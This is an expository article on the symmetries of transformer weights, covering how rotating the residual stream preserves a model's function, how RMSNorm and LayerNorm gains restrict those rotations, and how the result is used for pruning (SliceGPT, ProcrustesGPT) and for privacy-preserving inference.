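# Symmetries of transformer weights beyond permutation: rotations of the residual stream and the role of layer normalisation

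## When two sets of weights compute the same function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. For any trained network, many other settings of the weights give exactly the same output on every input. The simplest way to find one is to reorder the hidden units of a layer, moving their weights with them. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have a much larger set of symmetries. Their layers pass information through a single vector space, and one can rotate that whole space by any angle, adjusting the weights to match, without changing what the model computes.

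This redundancy complicates comparing or averaging two trained models. Their weights may differ in every entry even though both models compute the same function in different coordinates, and anyone who ignores the coordinates when comparing them will find differences that aren't real. Which changes of coordinates leave the function unchanged depends on the transformer's architecture.

### The transformer block

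A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix supplies a vector of length d for each token. Stacked as rows, the vectors of N tokens make an N-by-d matrix X. With activations as rows, a weight matrix W multiplies from the right, as XW, and a change of basis Q turns X into XQ. (Much of the literature uses columns and writes Wx, which is the same thing transposed.)

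The rest of the model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds something to X:

X ← X + F(norm(X))

F alternates between an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and norm is a normalisation step. The running sum X is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. They point out that this linear structure is unusual, since even ResNets, the image networks from which the additive design comes, have activation functions on their stream.

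The block above is "pre-norm" because it normalises before F. The original transformer instead computed norm(X + F(X)), which *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls post-layer normalisation, or "post-norm". *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) says pre-norm is now standard because exploding gradients make post-norm models unstable to train. The title of *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) suggests that post-norm still has advocates. Pre-norm models need one more normalisation after the last block, because the stream has by then accumulated the output of all the blocks and, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) notes, usually has a high variance.

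Two kinds of normalisation are in common use. Both act on each row x of X separately. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced in *Layer Normalization*:

LayerNorm(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ g + b, where μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ and σ = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²)

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors of length d. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it:

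RMSNorm(x) = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ g, where RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²)

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in experiments and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. The paper's general form of RMSNorm also allows a bias. When the mean of x is zero, the RMSNorm and LayerNorm formulas agree.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different results for a vector whose mean is not zero. Take x = (9, 3, 3, 1), with all gains 1 and no bias. The mean is 4, the standard deviation 3 and the root mean square 5. RMSNorm divides x by 5 and returns (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2), a shorter vector in the same direction. LayerNorm returns (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1), which points in a different direction because LayerNorm subtracts 4 from every coordinate before dividing by 3. Unequal gains change the direction in both cases, since they stretch some coordinates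 more than others.

An attention layer moves information from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices of its own. Write Z for norm(X). A head computes queries ZW_Q, keys ZW_K and values ZW_V, each with one row per token and d_h columns, where d_h is usually d divided by the number of heads. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores in a row and divides them by their sum, turns them into positive proportions that add up to 1. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, and the output matrix W_O maps the mixture back to length d:

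head(Z) = softmax((ZW_Q)(ZW_K)ᵀ / √d_h) · ZW_V · W_O

The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) defines attention this way, leaving out the constant √d_h. Textbooks more often concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because that matrix splits into one block per head.

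The feed-forward layer treats every token separately:

FF(Z) = φ(ZW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The coordinates of ZW₁ + b₁ are the layer's hidden units, or neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as stream dimensions. The activation function φ acts on each hidden unit separately. ReLU, the simplest, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is similar but smooth. Some models add a gate, which uses a second input matrix W₃ and multiplies its output by the output of φ, unit by unit.

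*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for shrinking language models, describes all these cases with one pattern. Every layer applies an input matrix, then a nonlinear operation, then an output matrix. The input matrices are the model's read matrices, and the output matrices are its write matrices.

| Part of the model | Read matrices | Write matrices |
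|---|---|---|
| Embedding | none | W_E |
| Attention head | W_Q, W_K, W_V | W_O |
| Feed-forward layer | W₁, and W₃ if there is a gate | W₂ |
| Output layer, which scores the possible next tokens | W_U | none |

### Equivalence and symmetry

Two settings θ and θ′ of a network's weights are functionally equivalent when f(θ, x) = f(θ′, x) for every input x, where f(θ, x) is the network's output on x with weights θ. A symmetry is a rule for changing the weights that preserves the function for any starting weights. (Some authors call it a gauge transformation, a term from physics.) Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all g, θ and x, where g·θ is the result of applying the transformation g to θ. They distinguish this from weaker conditions, such as preserving the outputs only on one batch of data.

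Two settings of the weights can be equivalent, meaning that they compute the same function, even if no known symmetry relates them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) from one number x. With a = 0, the unit outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling of units turns one setting into the other.

Symmetries compose. Applying one after another gives a symmetry again, doing nothing counts as one, and each can be undone. A set of transformations with these properties is a group, provided that composition is associative, which it always is for transformations. The largest group of matrices needed is GL(n), all invertible n-by-n matrices. Inside it lies O(n), the orthogonal matrices. A matrix Q is orthogonal when its transpose is its inverse:

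QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I

The squared length of a row vector x is xxᵀ. If Q is orthogonal, then QQᵀ = I, so the squared length of xQ is xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ. Orthogonal matrices therefore preserve lengths, and the same computation shows that they preserve angles. They are the rotations about the origin together with the reflections, and we will call both "rotations". A permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, is also orthogonal. There are only n! permutations of n coordinates, but the rotations form a continuum.

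### Swapping two units, and rotating them

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and one output, without biases:

f(x) = ReLU(xW₁)w₂

Let W₁ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the hidden units receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Let w₂ be the column with entries 2 and 5. For the input (1, 2), the hidden units receive (3, −1). ReLU turns this into (3, 0), and the output is 3 · 2 + 0 · 5 = 6.

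We can swap the hidden units by replacing W₁ with W₁P and w₂ with Pᵀw₂, where P is the permutation matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hidden units now receive (−1, 3), ReLU gives (0, 3), and the output weights are 5 and 2, so the output is still 6. The swap preserves the output for every input because ReLU applies the same function to each coordinate separately, so swapping the coordinates before ReLU gives the same result as swapping them after.

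We can do the same with a rotation by 45 degrees, where Q has the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. We replace W₁ by W₁Q and w₂ by Qᵀw₂, whose entries are about −2.12 and 4.95. For the input (1, 2), the hidden units receive about (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 1.

| Network | Input | Hidden units receive | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
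| Original | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Swapped | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | 6 |
| Rotated | (1, 2) | (2.83, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) | 1 |
| Original | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Swapped | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Rotated | (0, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

No choice of output weights, Qᵀw₂ or any other, can repair the rotated network, as the last row shows. For the input (0, −1), the rotation leaves neither hidden unit positive before ReLU, so ReLU sets both to zero. The output is then zero whatever the output weights are, while the original network gives 5.

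Without the ReLU, the network would be xW₁w₂, and the rotation would not change its output. Since (xW₁Q)(Qᵀw₂) = xW₁w₂, the output would be 1 for the first input and 3 for the second, both before and after the rotation. Q would not have to be orthogonal either, since any invertible matrix A cancels against its inverse in (W₁A)(A⁻¹w₂).

### What the next operation lets through

The example generalises. Suppose that a vector h arrives at some operation φ, and that one wants to change its coordinates to hA. The change is harmless if some invertible matrix B satisfies

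φ(hA) = φ(h)B for every h

because the next weight matrix can then begin with B⁻¹ and undo it. So the transformations allowed at a point in a network are those that the next operation lets through. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of such A the intertwiner group of φ and compute it for several activation functions. If φ does nothing at all, every invertible matrix qualifies. For the sigmoid function only permutations do. For ReLU the group consists of permutations combined with positive rescalings: doubling the incoming weights of a unit and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing. The function tanh satisfies tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), so there one may also flip the sign of a unit. GELU, according to Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*,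 leaves permutations only.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether the algebra matters for a trained network. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs, then multiplied the weights of one layer by a random matrix placed just before the ReLU. They froze the network up to and including that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs to see how much of the original accuracy, about 87 per cent, would return. The lasting loss of accuracy was significantly smaller when the matrix was a permutation with positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation. The later layers cannot exactly undo the rotation, and in this network further training did not fully make up for it.

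The hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward layers feed directly into an activation function, which restricts their symmetries. The residual stream has no activation function on it. Only normalisation lies between the stream and the matrices that read from it, and RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 commutes with every rotation. However, each block adds its output to what is already in the stream, so both must be in the same coordinates, and the same rotation Q must apply from the embedding to the output layer. Godfrey and colleagues found a corresponding restriction for residual networks in general, where layers joined by a chain of residual connections must share one transformation.

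### Permutations first

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetry of hidden units in 1990. He used it to show that a search for good weights can be limited to a cone-shaped part of the weight space, because that part contains a reordered copy of every network. Three years later, he and two co-authors showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that the permutations and sign flips of tanh networks together form a group. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs from 1992 and 1993 that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips.

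Interest revived when researchers began trying to align separately trained networks, which means choosing the version of one network, among its equivalents, that is closest to another network. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ permutations for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for the image classifier ResNet50. It gives three algorithms for finding a good permutation. All three search only permutations, as did most methods before and for some time after. The paper notes that other symmetries exist, such as rescaling, and that their importance "remains unclear".

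Leaving out rotations was a large omission for transformers. Nine months before *Git Re-Basin* appeared in September 2022, Elhage and colleagues observed that one can rotate the residual stream, without changing the function the model computes, by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it. They mostly set normalisation aside. Ashkboos and colleagues proved the result with normalisation included in 2024, in order to compress models, and in 2025 *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* used rotations inside the attention layers to merge models.

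## Why rotating the residual stream leaves the output unchanged

The theorem that Ashkboos and colleagues proved in 2024 covers transformers that use RMSNorm without gains. (One has to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm first, and learned gains left in place cut the freedom to reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows.) Let Q be any orthogonal d-by-d matrix. Making all of the following changes together leaves the model's output the same for every input:

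| Weights | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of tokens, and of positions if there is one | W_E | W_E Q |
| Every read matrix | W_in | QᵀW_in |
| Every write matrix and its bias | W_out, b_out | W_out Q, b_out Q |
| Output layer | W_U | QᵀW_U |
| Biases of the read matrices and the output layer | b_in, b_U | b_in, b_U |

Ashkboos and colleagues analysed a network that applies normalisation after the residual addition. The training-algorithm paper *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for pre-norm transformers, and the proof below also uses the pre-norm arrangement.

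### The proof, one block at a time

The claim is that wherever the original model has X in its residual stream, the changed model has XQ. This is true at the start, because each row of W_E Q is the matching row of W_E multiplied by Q. Now suppose that it is true at the input of some block. The original block computes X + F, where

F = φ(RMSNorm(X)W_in + b_in)W_out + b_out

and φ stands for everything that happens between the read and write matrices. In a feed-forward layer φ is the activation function, and in an attention layer it is the softmax and the mixing of values. The changed block starts from XQ and proceeds as follows.

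1. Q preserves the length of every row x. The root mean square is the length divided by √d, so RMS(xQ) = RMS(x).
2. RMSNorm therefore commutes with Q: RMSNorm(xQ) = xQ / RMS(x) = RMSNorm(x)Q.
3. The changed read matrix cancels the rotation: RMSNorm(X)Q · QᵀW_in = RMSNorm(X)W_in. So φ receives exactly the numbers it received in the original model, and returns the same result.
4. The changed write matrix and bias put that result into the new coordinates, which gives FQ.
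5. The addition gives XQ + FQ = (X + F)Q.

The next block therefore receives the original stream multiplied by Q, and the same argument applies to each later block. After the last block, the final normalisation and output layer compute RMSNorm(X)Q · QᵀW_U = RMSNorm(X)W_U, so the next-token scores are unchanged.

A rotation changed the output of the small ReLU network in the previous section because it reached the ReLU. In a transformer, the read matrix removes the rotation Q before the nonlinear operation and the write matrix restores it afterwards. Q therefore does not have to commute with that operation, as Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) point out in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. Queries, keys, attention scores and hidden units have the same values in both models, and only the residual stream is rotated.

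We can check this by hand in two dimensions. Let the stream hold x = (3, 4), and let Q be the quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so that xQ = (−4, 3). The block has one ReLU hidden unit with read weights (2, −1), write weights (1, 2) and no biases.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Root mean square | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| After RMSNorm | (0.85, 1.13) | (−1.13, 0.85) |
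| Read weights | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Hidden unit | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Write weights | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Added to the stream | (0.57, 1.13) | (−1.13, 0.57) |
| Stream after the block | (3.57, 5.13) | (−5.13, 3.57) |

The quarter turn takes (0.85, 1.13) to (−1.13, 0.85), so normalising and then turning gives the same result as turning and then normalising. It also takes (3.57, 5.13) to (−5.13, 3.57), as step 5 requires.

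### One rotation for the whole stream

Step 5 fails if a block reads its input in coordinates Q₁ and writes its output in different coordinates Q₂. The stream would then hold XQ₁ + FQ₂, and no single matrix in the next block could turn that sum back into X + F for every input. The whole model must therefore share one Q.

Gong and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with about a million randomly initialised weights, measuring the largest change in the predicted next-token distribution. One shared rotation changed essentially nothing, while a separate random rotation for each matrix caused a significant shift. Because the weights were untrained, the size of that shift is only weak evidence of how much separate rotations would damage a trained model. Gong and colleagues also note that the constraint would loosen if the blocks' outputs were so large that X hardly counted in the sum.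 A chain of different rotations, passed from block to block, would then nearly preserve the function.

Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for every block, because they found that the activations at different depths did not line up with one another. They got it by placing an extra matrix on the skip connection, the path along which X bypasses the layer on its way to the sum:

XQ₁ · (Q₁ᵀQ₂) + FQ₂ = (X + F)Q₂

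The model still computes the same function, but it is no longer an ordinary transformer. An ordinary skip connection has no weights to merge Q₁ᵀQ₂ into, so each block must multiply every token's vector by an extra d-by-d matrix. In the original architecture, all blocks must therefore share a single Q.

### What normalisation rules out

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix A could replace the orthogonal matrix Q, as in the small network without its ReLU. The stream would become XA and each read matrix would become A⁻¹W_in, so their product would still be XA · A⁻¹W_in = XW_in. Theus and colleagues accordingly list all invertible matrices as symmetries of linear layers, but only orthogonal ones as symmetries of RMSNorm.

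If A stretches a coordinate instead of rotating the residual stream, the output can change. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate, so that (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). The root mean square rises from 3.54 to 5.10. The read matrix can undo the doubling, but RMSNorm has already divided by the larger value, so the result is 0.69 times what it should be. For (4, 3), which becomes (8, 3), the factor is 0.59. Because the factor depends on the vector, no fixed read matrix can correct the error.

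For RMSNorm, the condition from the previous section is that some invertible B satisfies RMSNorm(xA) = RMSNorm(x)B for every x. This means xA is always a positive multiple of xB, so B⁻¹A sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Such a matrix is a multiple of the identity, so A = cB for a single number c > 0. Substituting this into the condition gives RMS(xA) = c · RMS(x), so A scales the length of every vector by c and is therefore a rotation times c.

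Scaling the residual stream by the factor c also leaves the output unchanged, because RMSNorm removes c. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) includes this scaling in its list of symmetries, multiplying everything written to the stream by cQ and the read matrices by Qᵀ alone. Negative values of c add no further symmetries, because flipping the sign of every coordinate is already an orthogonal transformation.

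In practice, this common scale is a slightly less robust symmetry than the rotation. Software usually adds a small constant under the root in RMSNorm to avoid dividing by zero. This makes rescaling only an approximate symmetry, but rotations remain exact because they don't change the vector's length. Some models also use one matrix for both the embedding and the output layer, with W_U = W_Eᵀ. A rotation preserves this equality, because (W_E Q)ᵀ = QᵀW_Eᵀ. Rescaling the stream multiplies W_E by c but leaves W_U unchanged, so these models allow only c = 1.

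### Counting the freedom

An orthogonal matrix has d² entries, but they have to meet conditions. Each of the d columns must have length 1, and each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs of columns must be perpendicular. The number of free dimensions is

d² − d − d(d − 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2

Rotations of a d-dimensional space have d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. That is 1 in the plane, the angle of rotation, and 3 in three dimensions. For d = 4,096, the width of Meta's language model Llama 2 7B, it is 8,386,560. Scaling the whole stream by a common factor adds one more. A purely linear stream would allow any invertible matrix, giving 4,096² = 16,777,216 degrees of freedom, so normalisation removes about half of them.

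Once the normalisation gains are folded into the adjacent weight matrices, one can move from any setting of Llama 2 7B's roughly 7 billion weights in about 8.4 million independent directions without changing any output. That is about one direction for every 800 weights.

### Deleting directions from the stream

Rotating a model does not change its size, so the theorem alone does not make the model smaller. However, it lets us choose the coordinates of the residual stream, and SliceGPT chooses them so that some can be removed.

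Suppose a two-dimensional stream only ever holds multiples of (3, 4). Both coordinates are needed, but the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) takes (3, 4) to (5, 0), so afterwards the second coordinate is always zero. We can then delete that coordinate, along with the weights that read and write it, without changing the output, provided RMSNorm still divides by the original d when taking the mean. Theus and colleagues use the reverse step to fit a model into a wider stream without changing its function.

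Real streams do not lie exactly in a smaller space, so SliceGPT deletes the directions in which they are smallest on average. Ashkboos and colleagues run sample text through the model and collect the normalised activations X at each block. They compute C = XᵀX, summed over the texts, and use its eigenvectors, sorted by decreasing eigenvalue, as the columns of that block's Q. These are the principal components of the activations. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of the corresponding new coordinate, so the last coordinates are the smallest on average. Deleting them means deleting the last rows of the read matrices, the last columns of the write matrices and the embedding, and the last rows and columns of the matrices on the skip connections. Because the rotation is exact, all the error comes from the deletion.

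The rotation is essential. When Ashkboos and colleagues tried deleting the columns with the smallest norm in the original coordinates, perplexity on the text collection WikiText-2 rose into the thousands after just a few columns. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) With rotation, they could delete a quarter of the stream's dimensions at the following cost:

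| Model | Original perplexity | SliceGPT, 25% deleted | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 8.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 6.30 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.98 |

SparseGPT, the competing method, sets two of every four weights to zero, so it removes more weights than SliceGPT does here. Slicing degraded OPT, an older family of models from Meta, less than it degraded Llama 2. In OPT a few directions dominate the activations, while in Llama 2 the variance is spread more evenly, so fewer directions can be removed without much loss.

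The paper's best-known result is that Llama 2 70B kept 99 per cent of its performance on five standard question-answering tests after losing a quarter of its parameters and then receiving some further training. Without that training, it kept 96 per cent when the sample text came from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that the researchers describe as similar to the tests, and 91 per cent when the text came from WikiText-2. Even so, the smaller model ran on five consumer graphics cards instead of seven, with 64 per cent of the original computation. Ashkboos and colleagues also acknowledged that, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, it was better at the time to start with a smaller model.

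Their experiments also show the importance of computing Q accurately. After a quarter of the dimensions were deleted, Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 7.01 with eigenvectors computed in single precision and 4.89 with double precision, using the same amount of sample text.

The matrices on the skip connections offset part of the reduction in model size. Llama 2 7B has 32 attention layers and 32 feed-forward layers, so it needs about 64 of these matrices. After a 25 per cent cut to the width of the residual stream, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, and together they add about 600 million parameters. The model then shrinks by about 16 per cent instead of 25.

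### Compression after SliceGPT

Several groups have since used the same theorem but chosen Q differently. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) describes two methods, RotPruner and DenoiseRotator, that learn the rotations instead of computing principal components, and notes that they too leave matrices that cannot be merged into existing weights. The same shared rotation also helps with low-precision arithmetic, and *GLF-Q* (2026) extends this use to image models.

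In *ProcrustesGPT*, Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025) look for rotations after which simpler matrices can approximate the weights well, rather than deleting directions. Their most successful choice is a sum of Kronecker products. The Kronecker product of two small matrices is a large matrix made of copies of one, each scaled by an entry of the other, so it takes few numbers to store. The method alternates between finding the best structured approximation of the rotated weights with the rotation Q fixed, and finding the Q that brings the rotated weights closest to that approximation. The second step is known as a Procrustes problem. SliceGPT is close to a special case in which the simple matrices have columns of zeros.

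At similar savings of about 15 to 16 per cent of the whole model, Grishina and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.54 for Llama 2 7B, against 7.60 with SliceGPT and 5.47 for the original. The average score on five question-answering tests was 64.6 per cent, against 54.6 with SliceGPT and 69.0 for the original. Their method did worse than a competing one, DISP-LLM, under heavier compression. When they removed 36 per cent of the parameters, leaving the embedding and output layer alone, perplexity rose to 19.55 with Kronecker products and 14.20 with another kind of structured matrix, against 10.92 with DISP-LLM. Grishina and colleagues also found a way to store the skip matrices in less space. Nearly every orthogonal matrix has the form (I + K)(I − K)⁻¹, where Kᵀ = −K, so they need to store only the d(d − 1)/2 entries of K above the diagonal.

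Thrash and colleagues (September 2026) went back to deleting directions but questioned the criterion. A direction in which the activations are small may still matter a great deal to the layers that follow. Their method estimates a second matrix H, which measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to a small disturbance of the stream in each direction. For a single direction u, written as a row vector of length 1, SliceGPT minimises uCuᵀ, the average squared size of the activations along u. Thrash and colleagues minimise the product

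(uCuᵀ)(uHuᵀ)

which is small if the activations hardly use the direction or the output hardly depends on it. If the output were equally sensitive to all directions, the two criteria would agree. For many directions at once the exact problem is hard, so they minimise an upper bound on it, which again requires only eigenvectors.

The new criterion gave lower perplexity than SliceGPT on all five instruction-tuned models tested and at every level of deletion. With 30 per cent of the dimensions deleted, Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 30.14, compared with 57.17 under SliceGPT, but this was still well above the original model's 11.76. Reasoning also suffered. Llama 3.1 8B solved 85.3 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems before deletion. After losing 30 per cent of its dimensions, it solved 55.1 per cent with the new criterion and 52.8 per cent with SliceGPT. Choosing better directions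 to delete helps, but these models seem to use nearly all of their residual stream, and rotating it cannot create unimportant directions.

### Running a model in secret coordinates

The theorem also has a use in privacy. Someone who cannot run a large model locally may convert their text into embedding vectors on their own computer and send only the vectors to a server, which runs the blocks. This protects the text very little, because the embedding tables of open models are public and the server's operator can look up the token whose embedding is closest to each vector received.

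Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, propose rotating the vectors first. The client picks a secret Q, builds it into the weights of the blocks and uploads those weights once. From then on the client sends XQ instead of X. The server carries out the whole computation in rotated coordinates and returns a rotated result, which the client turns back before applying the output layer at home. To let every rotation through, they replaced each normalisation layer with an RMSNorm that has a single learned number as its gain. Models trained from scratch with this change had perplexities at most 2 per cent higher. (Moving the gains into the read matrices before rotating would also have worked, without changing the function.)

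They tested the scheme on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models fine-tuned on medical abstracts. Without the rotation, an attacker looking for the nearest embedding found the right token among the ten best guesses more than 35 per cent of the time. With the rotation, the strongest attack they tried succeeded at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

Much of this protection comes from the fine-tuning. The server's operator has both the public weights and the rotated ones, and if they differ only by Q, comparing them reveals Q. Yukhimchuk and colleagues designed attacks on this principle, and the attacks' accuracy fell to near-random only after fine-tuning at a high learning rate had moved the private weights away from the public ones. The proof relies on rotations preserving vector lengths, but an attacker can also exploit this property. If the client keeps the public embedding table, the lengths alone identify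 almost every token. Whatever table the client uses, the operator can still see distances between vectors, repeated tokens and attention scores. The researchers offer no cryptographic guarantee, and they warn that reusing a secret rotation may allow stronger attacks than theirs.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) draws a new secret matrix A for each batch of text instead of using a fixed one. A multiplies the activations X from the left, so it mixes the vectors of different tokens without mixing the stream's coordinates. An outside processor can multiply the mixed activations by a public weight matrix W, because (AX)W = A(XW). A need not be orthogonal, but most of the other operations have to run inside trusted hardware (a protected part of a computer that its operator cannot inspect), where the mixing can be undone.

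## What layer normalisation allows: rotations, permutations and signs

The rotation theorem requires RMSNorm without gains, but most trained models have gains, and many use LayerNorm. These models usually still allow every rotation of the residual stream if one first moves parts of the normalisation into the neighbouring weight matrices. If every normalisation layer has to stay where it is, with at most new values for its gains and bias, a typical model allows only permutations of the stream's coordinates, in some cases with sign changes.

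We begin with the stricter requirement. A rotation Q passes through a normalisation layer if

norm′(xQ) = norm(x)Q for every x

where norm′ is a layer of the same kind whose gains and bias may differ from the original's. The read matrices can then change to QᵀW_in, exactly as in the theorem. Leaving aside the common scale of the stream, there are four cases:

| Normalisation | Gains | Rotations that pass through | Free dimensions for d = 4,096 |
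|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | none | all of O(d) | 8,386,560 |
| LayerNorm | none | those that send the all-ones vector to plus or minus itself | 8,382,465 |
| RMSNorm | distinct, left in place | signed permutations | 0 |
| LayerNorm | distinct, left in place | permutations, with or without a sign change of all coordinates at once | 0 |

The previous section dealt with RMSNorm without gains. The other three cases need an argument.

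### LayerNorm and the all-ones vector

LayerNorm subtracts μe from x, where e is the row vector (1, 1, …, 1) and μ = xeᵀ/d is the mean of x. This removes the component of x along e, so adding any multiple of e to x leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged. No other direction has this property.

A rotation Q turns a shift along e into a shift along eQ. For the rotated model to compute the same function, a shift along eQ must also leave LayerNorm's output unchanged. So eQ must be a multiple of e, and since Q preserves lengths, eQ = e or eQ = −e.

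This condition is also sufficient when there are no gains. Let x = μe + v, where v has mean zero. Then xQ = ±μe + vQ. A vector has mean zero exactly when it is perpendicular to e, and Q preserves angles, so vQ also has mean zero. LayerNorm therefore removes ±μe and divides vQ by its standard deviation, which equals that of v because Q preserves lengths. This gives LayerNorm(xQ) = LayerNorm(x)Q.

The quarter turn from the previous section, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), so it fails the condition. For x = (3, 4), the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so LayerNorm returns (−1, 1). Turning this output gives (−1, −1), but turning x first gives (−4, 3), which LayerNorm sends to (−1, 1). No new read matrix can correct this, because LayerNorm sends (3, 4) and (4, 3) to different outputs, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), but returns (−1, 1) for both if they are turned first.

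In two dimensions, layer normalisation allows only the identity, the swap of the coordinates, the change of both signs, and the swap with both signs changed. In three dimensions, it allows a continuum of transformations, including any rotation about the axis (1, 1, 1). In general, Q can rotate the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to e, which gives (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. OLMo-7B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, has d = 4,096. According to Li and Shen, its LayerNorm has no learned parameters. This LayerNorm allows only 4,095 fewer degrees of freedom than the 8.4 million that RMSNorm would allow.

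### Gains left in place

Learned gains are much more restrictive. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the gains g on its diagonal, so that x ⊙ g = xD, and let D′ hold the new gains g′. For RMSNorm, the root mean square is the same before and after the rotation, and the requirement reduces to

QD′ = DQ

The entry in row i and column j of this equation is qᵢⱼg′ⱼ = gᵢqᵢⱼ, so g′ⱼ = gᵢ wherever qᵢⱼ is not zero. If column j had non-zero entries in two rows i and k, then gᵢ and gₖ would both equal g′ⱼ, which is impossible if the gains are distinct. Each column therefore has a single non-zero entry, which is 1 or −1 because the column has length 1, so Q is a signed permutation. The new gains are the old ones in a new order, without sign changes, because the stream vector already carries the sign.

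Although the quarter turn failed for LayerNorm, it is a signed permutation, so with gains of 1 and 2 it passes through RMSNorm if we swap the gains. A 45-degree turn would require D′ = QᵀDQ, which has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. It therefore does not pass through, because a vector of gains can only represent a diagonal matrix.

A real model has many normalisation layers on one residual stream, and they all share the same Q. Two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal to each other in every layer. John Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves this result and checks for such ties in the stored gains of five public models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-360M, and TinyLlama-1.1B). Ties within a single layer can be common. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates have exactly the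 same gain. But no two coordinates in any of the five models have equal gains across all layers, so Q must be a signed permutation.

For LayerNorm with distinct gains, both restrictions apply, so the transformation must be a signed permutation that sends the all-ones vector e to e or −e. A signed permutation sends e to the vector of its signs, so all its signs must agree. This leaves only permutations, with or without a sign change of the whole stream. If the stream changes sign, the LayerNorm bias must change sign too.

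The gains of LayerNorm only multiply vectors with mean zero, so the equation QD′ = DQ is required only for those vectors. This is enough to make it hold for all vectors, so no other rotations are allowed. The matrix QD′Qᵀ − D is symmetric and sends every vector with mean zero to zero, so it must equal ρeᵀe for some number ρ. Adding up the diagonal entries gives Σg′ = Σg + ρd. Adding up all the entries gives Σg′ = Σg + ρd², because eQ = ±e. For d > 1, both can be true only if ρ = 0, which gives QD′ = DQ.

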